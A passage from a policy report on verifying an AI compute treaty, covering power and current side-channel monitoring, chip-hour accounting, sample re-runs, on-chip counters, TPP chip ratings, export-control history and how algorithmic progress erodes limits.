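None of these signals directly shows the number format. Even a tap that can read the numbers passing between chips may mislead, because some developers send numbers in 4 bits and multiply them in 8 or 16. The module also can't detect when a chip skips multiplications by zero. Skipping them saves most of the energy they would have used, so a large job full of zeros can look like a smaller one without them. Nor can the module separate useful work from waste, because repeated calculations draw power like any others. Chips often repeat calculations because storing the earlier results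 would take too much memory, and after a crash they redo every step since the last saved copy.

A module could find the format by reading the programs sent to the chip. Petrie and colleagues' proposed processor would be in the right place to do this, since it sits between the chip and its outside connections. But the analysis would require confirming from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared work, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an unsolved research problem. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open whether measurements that work on any chip could cover every case.

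### From power to operations

Every operation uses energy, so a power reading seems to promise an operation count:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is what the chip draws when it isn't computing. Energy per operation is difficult to account for because it varies a lot, even on one chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured it on NVIDIA's A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The operation that used the least energy, an 8-bit multiplication of zeros, took 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the one that used the most, at 32 bits, took 19.5. The number format alone changed the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.9, because some values switch more transistors than others. The team could not control the chip's clock, but estimated that changing its speed and voltage would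 add another factor of about 1.5.

They then calculated how much hidden computation a power reading could not rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. If the inspector knows only that the declared 16-bit work ran, and ran in that format, the share is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. In the worst case, the power reading rules out none of the hidden work that the chip had time to do. The declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, and hidden 8-bit work, which runs twice as fast, fills the other 58% of the time (0.58 × 2 = 1.16).

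This is an upper bound, and no real schedule may reach it. In a test, though, the team hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity behind a reading that looked honest. Further knowledge lowers the bound, and each row of the table keeps the conditions above it:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Largest hidden share |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work takes, from re-running it, and the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
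| Hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as layers of a real 8-bit language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second row requires a way to read the clock from outside, and nobody has one ready to deploy. Without it, re-running the work lowers the bound only to about 1. The third row makes the largest proportional difference, but it is an assumption about the operator. The assumption is reasonable because multiplying zeros trains nothing, though Kimpson and colleagues measured only two configurations of a single layer.

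The formula gives 1.11 at the mixed site's 40% utilisation if only the format of the declared work is confirmed. Using the energy cost of the real language-model layers lowers this to 0.22. If all 800 chips behaved like that A100, the site could hide about 0.5 × 10^24 8-bit operations on top of the declared 0.88 × 10^24. A power meter alone therefore couldn't show that the site had complied.

Three more A100s gave results within 2 to 3% of the first, so an inspector can probably calibrate one chip and apply the result to others of the same model. Applying it to another maker's chips is much riskier. The 0.34 in the table assumes a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation between the inspector's hardware and the operator's. That figure rises to 0.54 if the difference is 0.2, the team's illustrative value for chips from different makers. Even within NVIDIA's range, power is a poor substitute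 for a chip's rating. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives 1.0 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for an H100 server and about 0.66 for a liquid-cooled GB200 server. A reading of one megawatt could therefore mean fewer than 800 H100-equivalents or about 1,500.

### Recognising the kind of work

Researchers have had much more success identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an NVIDIA H200 NVL and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work, mainly by the frequencies in the signal. The clearest sign of training was a drop in current when the chip updated the model's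 parameters, a step limited by memory.

Kimpson (2026) tested a different method on the same type of chip in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He trained software only on examples of permitted work and had it flag anything else, so the inspector needed no examples of forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had suggested this kind of check in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought it would be difficult to classify a determined state's work from power alone, but that temporary access to the operator's code would make classification more feasible.

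A meter for the whole building is easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that detects training by its rhythm in the building's power use and tracks that rhythm as it drifts, using a meter that takes at least two readings per second. The paper tests the software only on simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

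For comparison, the table includes *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which used readings from the chips' own counters, such as temperature, power and memory use.

| Source | Measurement | Chips tested | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, outside the chip | One H200 NVL | 97% accuracy | 48–88% of training detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
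| Kimpson | Current, outside the chip | One H200 NVL | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% detected |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | Power of a whole building | None (simulation) | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% over a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own counters | Nine NVIDIA models | 98.2% accuracy | 43% accuracy |

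Disguising training usually slows it or requires more compute. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the slowdown was 28 to 69%. The disguise that worked best against the building meter didn't slow the chips, but in small experiments the developer needed 93 to 267% more compute to get an equally good model. An inspector can't rely on these penalties staying high, since nobody has had a strong reason to reduce them yet.

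Kimpson's near-perfect figures come from one chip running one small model, with an operator who didn't adapt to the detector. They also depend on how good the recordings of permitted work are. If a permitted job is missing from the recordings, the monitor may sound an alarm almost constantly, which the inspector will at least notice. But the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm if an operator has tampered with the recordings.

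False alarms could be a problem too. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 800 chips would produce about 65,000 false alarms in thirty days. The rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm, but a treaty would need a rule for deciding which alarms to investigate.

Every physical chip in the table is NVIDIA's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an earlier method that used records of power, network traffic and chip activity. It reached 95% across ten model designs, but only with operators who weren't hiding anything. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their software on one NVIDIA data-centre chip and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%, which gives some reason for optimism about new hardware. But software trained on gaming chips often fell below 50% on data-centre chips, so the method doesn't transfer automatically,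 and an Ascend or a TPU differs from an H200 more than a gaming chip does.

Detecting training also doesn't measure how much of it took place. The mixed site's job is training whether it uses 16 bits or 8. These methods give an inspector the number of hours each chip spent on training, and turning those hours into operations takes further steps.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Compute accounting means comparing the compute a site used with the compute its declared jobs account for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives three options for doing this with sensors outside the chip. All three need separate evidence that the declared jobs took place.

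The simplest option counts the hours that chips were active and assumes that the operator ran every job efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Electricity meters on the servers can count active chip-hours, a unit that works the same way for every maker's chips. The weak point is that the inspector has to assume a utilisation, and real values range from under 1% to about 90%. If the assumed figure is too low, an efficient operator has chip-hours left over for hidden work, while too high a figure leaves an honest but inefficient operator unable to explain all of its chip-hours.

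Suppose the inspector assumes that chips run at 60% of their peak speed, a little above the best published results for training. The mixed site's 910Cs were active for 216,000 chip-hours. If they ran at 30%, as in one of Huawei's published runs, the declared job would account for only half of those hours. Even though the owner has hidden nothing, the other 108,000 chip-hours would be enough for 0.35 × 10^24 operations at 8 bits. If H200s ran at 43%, the best figure Meta reported for the similar H100, the declared job would account for 72% of their hours. Assuming 30% for Huawei's chips would remove the unfairness, but an owner whose 910Cs reached 60% could then use half of the chip-hours secretly.

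The second option estimates the number of operations from power use and compares it with the declared total. Besides the uncertainty about energy, the inspector has to allow for repeated calculations. Training usually takes six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forwards and four to work out the corrections. If the chip repeats the whole forward pass to save memory, it does eight, a third more than the model needs. If the treaty allows for this, every operator gets the extra third, including those with enough memory not to need it. Otherwise, honest operators are forced to train less efficiently.

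For training, the second option doesn't combine well with the first. The first assumes that operators train as fast as they can, which often involves repeating calculations, while the strictest version of the second assumes that they repeat none.

The third option checks whether each chip-hour has the power or traffic pattern that the declared job should produce. It doesn't need an estimate of utilisation, because a slow job has its own pattern. But an operator might find a way to finish the declared work sooner while keeping the expected pattern. The inspector also needs a trustworthy recording for every job and every type of chip. Making the recordings on the inspector's own hardware avoids some tampering, but the manufacturer could have compromised that hardware too.

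As Scher and Thiergart describe it, accounting can leave some chip-hours unexplained, as long as the operator shows that they are too few for a violation. At 8 bits and 60% utilisation, a run of 10^24 operations would take 38% of the mixed site's chip-hours for the month. If the declared jobs account for 70%, the remaining 30% is too little for a separate banned run, although one could be spread over several months or sites.

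The draft's lower threshold requires approval for a run of 10^22 operations, which would take only 0.4% of the month's chip-hours, or about 2,200. None of these methods is nearly that precise, so at large sites the approval rule would depend mostly on honest declarations, inspections and whistleblowers.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting traffic instead of measuring it. A group of, say, 128 chips could have fast links to each other and an outside connection that is fast enough for serving text but too slow for training. This looked more promising before developers learned to train over ordinary internet connections, but it would still make a secret training run slower and less convenient.

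### The European method

The European Union already asks developers to estimate training compute. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP generally counts as general-purpose, and one above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold, which is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft's ban.

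The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to make the estimate in an annex to its guidelines. The hardware-based approach multiplies the same four quantities as the formula above. The architecture-based approach calculates the operations from the design of the model and the amount of training data. For an ordinary language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2.1 trillion tokens, this comes to:

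- 6 × 70 billion × 2.1 trillion = 0.88 × 10^24 operations

The mixed site performs this many operations in thirty days at 16 bits. The architecture-based figure doesn't depend on the number format, because the model needs the same number of multiplications in any format. At 8 bits the site would finish the job in 15 days, or process 4.2 trillion tokens in thirty. An inspector who could confirm the size of the model and the amount of data would therefore not need to know the format.

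The two approaches can still give different answers. If the chips repeated the whole forward pass, they performed 1.18 × 10^24 operations, and the run would be legal under one method and banned under the other. A treaty should specify which one to use. The architecture-based method seems better for a limit on training runs, since repeated calculations save memory but don't improve the model.

The guidelines require estimates to be accurate within 30%, according to the trade news site PPC Land. That margin is workable for a law whose thresholds mainly trigger paperwork and safety duties. Under a ban with a limit of 10^24, the same margin would mean that a declared 0.88 × 10^24 could be 1.15 × 10^24, which is over the limit. A developer would have to declare less than 0.77 × 10^24 to be clearly under it.

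The European method also relies on developers to report on themselves and keep records of how they made their estimates. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). These powers give companies with European customers good reason to keep accurate records, but a government that had secretly decided to break a treaty would have no such reason. The method is therefore more useful for making declarations than for checking them.

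### Where the error comes from

The next table varies one quantity at a time for the mixed site's thirty days, starting from 0.88 × 10^24 operations.

| What the inspector doesn't know | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chips used 16 or 8 bits | 0.88 × 10^24 | 1.77 × 10^24 |
| Whether utilisation was 30% or 50% | 0.66 × 10^24 | 1.10 × 10^24 |
| Energy per operation of the 910C and Ironwood, within a factor of two | 0.65 × 10^24 | 1.36 × 10^24 |
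| Both format and utilisation | 0.66 × 10^24 | 2.21 × 10^24 |

Number format is the largest source of error, and better meters don't help much with it. It also changes how accurately the inspector needs to know utilisation. At 16 bits the job broke the limit if utilisation was above 45%, and at 8 bits if it was above 23%. An inspector who knows that the chips used 8 bits doesn't need a precise figure, because almost any serious training job exceeds 23%. But at 16 bits, the inspector would have to tell 40% from 45%.

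The energy row applies only if the inspector estimates operations from power use. It assumes that the inspector has calibrated the meter on H200s and that the other two chips could use anywhere from half to twice as much energy per operation, which is roughly the spread between NVIDIA's own servers. This error is the easiest to reduce, since a few days of testing on a sample of each chip should shrink it to a few percent for a known job in a known format. Until then, the inspector would have to give owners of 910Cs and TPUs either a wider margin or a harsher estimate than owners of NVIDIA chips, because all the published measurements are for NVIDIA chips.

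### Charging at the ceiling

The most cautious rule charges every chip-hour at the chip's peak rate in its fastest format, whatever the chip really did. An inspector then needs only a register and a way to count active hours. The mixed site would use up 10^24 operations in less than seven days. The rule is very hard to cheat, but it greatly overstates what most owners do, and by different amounts for different chips. The last column shows the overcharge for a 16-bit training job at 40% utilisation:

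| Chip | Fastest rate ÷ 16-bit rate | Operations charged ÷ operations performed |
|---|---|---|
| H200, Ascend 910C, Ironwood | 2 | 5 |
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 3.7 | 9 |
| B200 | 4 | 10 |
| B300 | 6 | 15 |
| Rubin | 8.75 | 22 |

This rule favours owners of older chips such as the 910C over owners of Rubins, because the older chips have no 4-bit circuits to count. Slow software puts 910C owners at a disadvantage, however. A 910C that achieves only 30% utilisation is counted as doing 6.7 times the work it actually does.

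A more practical ceiling would assume 60% utilisation instead of 100%. The mixed site could then train for 11 days a month at 8 bits before reaching the limit. The ceiling should be the same for all makers and, like the rating, make no allowance for slow software.

Counting every hour would also penalise data centres that only serve users. The current probes could help here, because they are best at separating training from inference. An inspector could count only the hours that look like training, and set a lower confidence threshold for sites with many chips.

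### Re-running samples

An operator who wants a lower charge could declare the format, the model and the data, and let the inspector re-run randomly chosen parts of the job on a cluster that both sides trust. Arithmetic at 8 bits rounds differently from arithmetic at 16, so a false declaration of the format should show up in the results. If a share q of the job's segments is false and the inspector re-runs k of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

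chance = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If a tenth of the segments are false, re-running 30 chosen at random gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false segment. For a job with 1,000 segments, that takes 3% of the job's compute.

Exact comparison is easier for some makers' chips than for others. Rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds up its products, and the fastest GPU software often lets that order vary from run to run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that Google's TPUs have long produced repeatable results. NVIDIA's customers might have to accept either slower software or a looser comparison, and the latter could miss a small change of format.

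The trusted cluster also needs chips of every type it checks. NVIDIA's are easy to buy, at least outside China. Google mostly rents out its TPUs, so it would have to supply some to a facility it doesn't control. To check Huawei's 910C, the American side would have to accept Huawei hardware in a cluster its own inspectors rely on. The inspector could re-run a Huawei job on NVIDIA chips instead, but might then mistake ordinary differences between the chips for cheating.

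Re-running the declared work shows that it is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. Even if re-running confirms the mixed site's job of 0.88 × 10^24 operations, a third of the site's chip-hours are still unexplained at an assumed 60% utilisation. Those hours would be enough for another 0.88 × 10^24 operations at 8 bits, which the owner could use to train the declared model further. The inspector therefore also has to use power or traffic measurements to check that the chips spent the whole month on the declared job at its declared speed.

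### Trusting the chip's own counters

The most precise readings would come from inside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that count clock cycles or other signs of activity and sign their reports with a secret key unique to each device. A separate counter for each number format would remove the largest error in the budget above, and a direct count of operations would also remove the need to estimate utilisation.

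The counters are only as reliable as the hardware and software that produce them. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that an operator cannot alter the readings or send false ones, and they acknowledge that preventing this would take special hardware protection. Gargiulo and Kulp prefer an external probe, which has only one signal but belongs to the inspector, because software under the operator's control reads the ordinary counters and could replay old readings from permitted work.

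Trust in the counters would also depend on the chip maker's nationality. An American inspector in China would probably trust the counters in a well-protected H200 more than those in a 910C, because Huawei could have designed the 910C's counters to read low. Inspectors could then count NVIDIA chips in China at their exact use and Huawei chips at the ceiling rate. China might not want American chips to send signed reports from its data centres.

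A treaty could avoid that division by counting every chip at the same ceiling and lowering it only for evidence that doesn't depend on the maker's claims. With no evidence, the mixed site could train for 11 days a month. If re-running confirmed that it used 16 bits, and power readings showed that the chips did nothing else, it could train for 23 days even with the 60% assumption. If the inspector could also confirm the model's size and the amount of data, the site could train for all 30 days. At present only the H200s could come close to qualifying for more than 11 days, because nobody has published the power recordings that this check would need for the 910C or Ironwood.

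## Checking the ratings and revising them

Every cap and every charge for use starts from a chip's declared TPP. A party that declared half the true figure could own twice as many chips as the treaty allows, and its register would still look complete. A rival has four main ways to check. The table shows what each would reveal about an H100, whose accepted rating is 15,840:

| Method | What it shows about the TPP | What the maker gives away |
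|---|---|---|
| Data sheet | 15,840, if the maker is honest | Nothing new |
| Training benchmark, at 40% utilisation | At least 6,300 | Software and how well it works |
| Timed matrix multiplication | At least 11,700 | Speed in every format |
| Inspection of the die | At most 18,700 | The layout of the circuits |

### Data sheets and laboratories

All four makers publish some figures, though Cerebras gives no dense rate. A published figure is useful mainly because a company can't easily advertise one speed to customers and declare a lower one to inspectors. That protection is weak for a chip that a government buys in secret.

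The United States no longer relies on data sheets alone for its own chip exports. Under the January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), H200s and similar chips qualify for case-by-case review only if an independent laboratory in the United States verifies their performance. Exporters must also explain any changes to a chip's specifications, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). This is a useful precedent because exporters, like owners under a cap, want their chips to be rated as slow.

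But the laboratory is in the country that wrote the rule. A treaty would need at least one laboratory on each side. Both sides would test every type of chip, and the higher result would count unless the owner could explain it.

### Timing a multiplication

An inspector picks chips at random from the racks, has each one multiply two large matrices, and divides the number of operations by the time. Two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices take about 1.1 trillion operations. If an H100 needs 1.5 milliseconds:

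- 1.1 trillion ÷ 0.0015 seconds = about 733 trillion operations per second
- 733 × 16 bits = a TPP of at least 11,700

At its rated peak the chip would need only 1.1 milliseconds. Chips usually fall short of their peak, partly because multiplying at full speed draws more power than the chip is allowed to use, so it lowers its clock. The shortfall varies by maker. In late 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis measured about 720 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the H100, 73% of its peak, but only about 620 trillion on AMD's MI300X, or 47%. An inspector who calculated the AMD chip's rating from its measured speed, assuming that every chip reaches 73% of its peak, would have rated it at 13,600 instead of 20,900.

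The numbers in the test matrices also affect a chip's measured speed. A chip switches fewer transistors when it processes matrices filled with a single repeated value than when it processes random ones, so it uses less power and can keep its clock higher. Inspectors should run both kinds and take the faster result. Neither kind should contain zeros, because some chips skip them.

An owner can still cheat by lowering the clock or the power limit before the inspectors arrive. The peak power that American exporters must declare would help inspectors detect this. If a server's power supply and cooling allow 700 watts per chip but the chips never draw more than 350 in the test, the owner should have to explain the difference. Sampling also catches faster chips hidden among slower ones. If a twentieth of a site's chips are the faster kind, testing 60 chips gives a 95% chance of including at least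 one of them.

The test reveals few secrets, since any customer could run it. NVIDIA's chips are the easiest to test because inspectors can buy their own for comparison. To test Huawei's chips, they would need a well-tuned program, which Huawei's engineers are best able to write. Google would have to let inspectors choose the physical chips rather than choosing which ones to rent to them. For Cerebras, even a mediocre result could narrow the estimates, since a WSE-3 that exceeded 7,900 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second would rule out the lower estimate of 8 H100-equivalents.

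### Shared benchmarks

MLPerf, the best-known set of AI benchmarks, comes from the industry group MLCommons. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a given accuracy. In the main division everyone uses the same model, participants publish their code, and competitors review one another's results.

NVIDIA and Google have submitted results regularly. Chinese research institutes, not Huawei, submitted the results for Huawei's Ascend 910 in training rounds in 2020 and 2021. Cerebras has long stayed out, and its chief executive has said he would rather have his engineers work on customers' problems.

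Even with full participation, MLPerf would be a poor way to check TPP, because it measures chips, links and software together. A result from an H100 running at 40% utilisation shows only that the chip's TPP is at least about 6,300, so a party could declare 7,000 and pass the check. The results are more useful for estimating utilisation.

China has a counterpart, AISBench, led by the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and Huawei's developer tools support it. If a treaty used benchmarks at all, inspectors could run both and keep the higher speed, so neither side would have to accept the other's test as the only one.

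### Opening the chip

Counting cores takes more than an X-ray. A laboratory has to open the package, strip the die layer by layer and photograph it, which destroys the chip. Cores are easy to recognise because they repeat, but counting the multipliers inside one takes an electron microscope and much more work.

The H100's die has 144 processing blocks, although only 132 are active in the product. With all of them running at the chip's maximum clock:

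- 144 × 4 × 512 × 2 × 1.98 billion = 1,168 trillion operations per second
- 1,168 × 16 bits = a TPP of about 18,700

A photograph doesn't show the clock speed. For a rival's chip, inspectors would have to assume a maximum based on similar designs, which makes the upper limit less certain than this calculation suggests.

NVIDIA and Huawei would lose few secrets by having their chips dissected, since commercial laboratories already buy and dissect them. Google would reveal more because it keeps most of its TPUs in its own data centres. Cerebras could avoid losing an expensive machine by supplying a wafer that had failed factory tests, and one of the wafer's 84 identical areas would be enough.

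Timing and dissection together put the H100's rating between 11,700 and 18,700, so a party could declare 12,000, which is 24% too low, without contradicting either test. The treaty could therefore use the upper limit until the owner provides evidence for a lower one, such as clock settings or proof that some cores can't run. This would give owners a reason to disclose, while still letting them keep the details secret if they accept a higher count.

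### Circuits that are switched off

Makers routinely sell chips with some circuits disabled. A large die often has a defect, so designers include spare cores and the factory turns off the bad ones. Counting the disabled circuits would raise the H100's rating by 9%, to 17,280. The rating of Cerebras's wafer would rise by about 8%, since roughly 900,000 of its 970,000 cores are active. A 28-core Ascend 950 would rise by 29%, from 6,800 to 8,752, and NVIDIA's H20 would count for about seven times as much.

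Silicon ratings are hard to cheat, but they count circuits that may never have worked toward an owner's total. They would also most disadvantage makers whose factories produce the most defects, probably Huawei at present. Rating the product as sold is fairer if the owner can't switch the disabled circuits back on.

Whether that's possible depends on how the maker disabled them. A factory can permanently cut off a core by breaking tiny links inside the chip, called fuses. A limit in firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip), such as Intel's microcode change, is easier to undo. In 2021 NVIDIA restricted cryptocurrency mining on its RTX 3060 gaming card, then accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction.

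NVIDIA made the A800 chip for China in 2022. The company told Reuters that the chip met the American limit and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", The Express Tribune reported. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* considered whether Chinese customers could restore the missing speed, but its only evidence was NVIDIA's statement. The American government can punish NVIDIA for a false statement, but it has no such power over Huawei, and China has limited power over NVIDIA.

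Even a physical limit should lower a chip's rating only after inspectors have tried and failed to undo it on sample chips. Otherwise the rating should count all the silicon on the chip. The parties could ignore differences of up to about 10% between the ratings with and without the limit, so that inspectors need not examine fuses on ordinary H100s and have more time for chips like the H20.

### How earlier ratings aged

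Governments have rated computers for export control for decades, but the ratings have not lasted. Before 2006 the United States used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second and included operations on short numbers. Ordinary processors then gained multimedia instructions, which do many short operations at once. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), CTP overstated these processors' capability for scientific work by up to a factor of two as a result.

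CTP also failed to separate clusters of cheap, widely available processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and which the Bureau considered more important for national security. The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counted only 64-bit floating-point operations:

APP = 64-bit operations per second, in trillions × weight

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. These weights roughly allowed for utilisation, based on how well each kind of machine performed on real applications and a standard benchmark. With a limit of 0.75, a vector machine came under control at 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion.

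APP would be useless for rating AI chips today. NVIDIA lists about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second for a board of eight B300s, or 1.25 trillion per chip, because it gave up most of the chip's 64-bit capacity to make room for 4-bit arithmetic. At a weight of 0.3, the B300 has an APP of about 0.38, half the 2006 limit, while the older H100 has an APP of 20. The Bureau stopped counting short operations because it considered them a distortion, but AI developers now want those operations most. TPP could become outdated in the same way if developers moved to a kind of computation that it doesn't count, such as sparse training or analogue circuits.

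In 2006 the Bureau considered including memory or interconnect bandwidth, or simply counting processors. It found that every alternative was hard to define or needed more of the makers' confidential data than CTP did. Needing confidential data would be a worse problem under a treaty, because the data would go to a rival government.

To carry old limits over to the new formula, the Bureau found a chip at the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. For the lowest limit, that chip was the Intel 386. The method is sensible, but the choice of chip affects the new limit when the new formula changes the ratio between chips' ratings. If a treaty replaced TPP with the fixed weights described earlier, a B200 would count as 3.18 H100-equivalents instead of 2.27. The MIRI draft's cap would then stay at 16 H100-equivalents if converted using H100s, but rise to about 22 if converted using B200s.

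Limits also need to be updated everywhere they appear. The Bureau admitted that it had raised its main CTP limit several times but repeatedly overlooked a related figure in another part of the rules. A treaty should state each number once and refer to it everywhere else.

### From bits × TOPS to TPP

The October 2022 controls multiplied bit length by TOPS, much as TPP does, but they didn't define "operation". Exporters complained that the industry had no agreed definition. A multiply-accumulate could count as one operation or two, which is enough to move a chip across a limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered publishing a guide to the calculation, but decided instead to rewrite the entry with its technical advisers. The new entry introduced TPP, which states explicitly how to count multiply-accumulates.

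The rewrite was also flawed. In answering one comment, the Bureau wrote that it had kept the limit on transfer speed between chips, but the new entry contains no such limit. The Bureau's drafters were specialists working in one language for one government, and treaty negotiators would have a harder job.

The two changes of metric also took very different amounts of time. People had been suggesting alternatives to CTP since 1999. The American government carried out its assessment in 2004, the Wassenaar countries agreed on the new formula in December 2005, and the American rule took effect in April 2006. In 2023 the Bureau, acting alone, replaced its formula 13 months after publishing it.

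### The A800 and the H800

NVIDIA needed less time than either. It had expected about $400 million in quarterly sales from China, and Fortune (2023) describes how it quickly introduced the A800 and H800, with transfer rates below the 600 GB/s criterion. It said A800 production began in the third quarter of 2022. That was either before the October rule or within weeks of it, depending on whether NVIDIA meant the calendar quarter or its own financial quarter.

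The A800's links ran at 400 GB/s instead of the A100's 600, and its other specifications were virtually the same. The version of the H800 that plugs into an ordinary server slot ran at 300 GB/s instead of 600, according to TechPowerUp. NVIDIA went well below the limit in both cases, probably because slower links hurt its customers less than slower arithmetic would have.

A cap on total TPP would not reward chips like these, but makers could still redesign chips to do more useful work per unit of TPP, for example by adding memory bandwidth. If a redesign takes weeks or months and a change to the formula takes years, the rating will usually be out of date. The parties therefore need to see new designs before the chips go on sale and to have a quick way to change the rules for them.

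### Who may change the formula

A fixed number is the simplest arrangement and has worked for some weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A kiloton measures the energy a bomb releases, so the cap means the same today as it did then. But TPP measures an input to AI development, and what developers can do with a given amount of it changes every year.

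The MIRI draft gives much of the work to a technical body. Its director-general can immediately change the limits on training runs and the size of unmonitored clusters if waiting would be a security risk. To last longer than 30 days, such a change needs the approval of the Executive Council, on which the United States and China each have a veto. The technical body can also propose changes to technical definitions, which are subject to the same veto.

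The emergency power covers the limits but apparently not the TPP formula. Suppose a new number format allowed one type of chip to count for half of what it should. The director-general could respond at once only by cutting the cap on clusters from 16 to 8, which would also halve the allowance of everyone with other chips. It would be better to let the body set a temporary rating for that type of chip.

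Scheduled review is slower. The draft requires a conference every three years, and Scher and colleagues accept that this may be too long for AI. In the United States, the Bureau promised in 2023 to review its parameters regularly but set no date.

The veto is the weak point of all these arrangements, because almost any change to the formula raises the ratings of one side's chips more than the other's. The parties could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what happens if they disagree. For example, a new chip could count at its fastest dense rate, with operations in every format given the 16-bit weight, until both sides approve a lower rating. The maker's government would then have to ask for the change, and it would gain nothing by refusing to discuss it.

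### Better algorithms

The most serious objection to a hardware limit is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. The MIRI draft relies on a 2024 estimate of threefold progress a year, but Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold. To hold capability constant, the cap on unmonitored clusters would have to fall as follows:

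| Years after signing | Cap at threefold progress | Cap at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.07 |

By the first review conference, the cap would have fallen to the level of gaming computers. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285, or 0.33 H100-equivalents. Two would exceed the cap in the middle column, and one would have more than four times the compute allowed in the last column. With sixfold progress, the threshold for banned training runs would also have to drop from 10^24 operations to about 5 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the draft now requires approval.

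Both rates come from a period when companies could research freely. The MIRI draft would ban most research into better training methods, so progress under it should be slower, though nobody knows by how much. Average rates can also mislead, because a single advance can bring a large jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself, about two years of progress at the older rate.

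The draft starts with some margin. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, 500 times the ban's limit. A run at the limit would match the models from those runs after 5.7 years if progress is threefold a year, or after 3.5 years if it is sixfold.

Supporters reply that the parties can lower the limit, as they also can under the version of the treaty published with the MIRI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft lets the technical body test models from declared training runs. The results would show how much capability a given amount of compute produces each year, which would help the parties decide when to lower the limit.

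Lowering the limit works well for chips that inspectors already monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that control of declared facilities and of new chip production would mostly still work under a much lower limit, and that the search for hidden chips would fail first. They use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which a policy stops working. Epoch AI's public survey, which looked only for large sites, identified the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to specific companies. At least hundreds of thousands have no known owner, and each of these matters more under a lower limit.

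Halving the cap therefore gains seven or eight months if progress is threefold a year, and less than five if it is sixfold. Each halving also makes the search harder. Halving the cap once or twice seems worthwhile. After that, the treaty would depend on the research ban and on how completely the parties had registered chips at the start.

As algorithms improve, the parties should lower the treaty's limits but keep the same hardware unit. An H100-equivalent still represents the same amount of arithmetic after an algorithm improves, and a count of chips or watts would lose its connection to capability just as quickly. The treaty could include a yearly reduction that continues unless the parties agree to stop it, so that a veto couldn't keep an outdated limit in force.

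### Whose unit it is

*China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted alone on remote access to chips. The U.S. rule sets its limit in TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by bit length. But the ministry objected to unilateral controls, and that calculation is not an American idea in any important sense.

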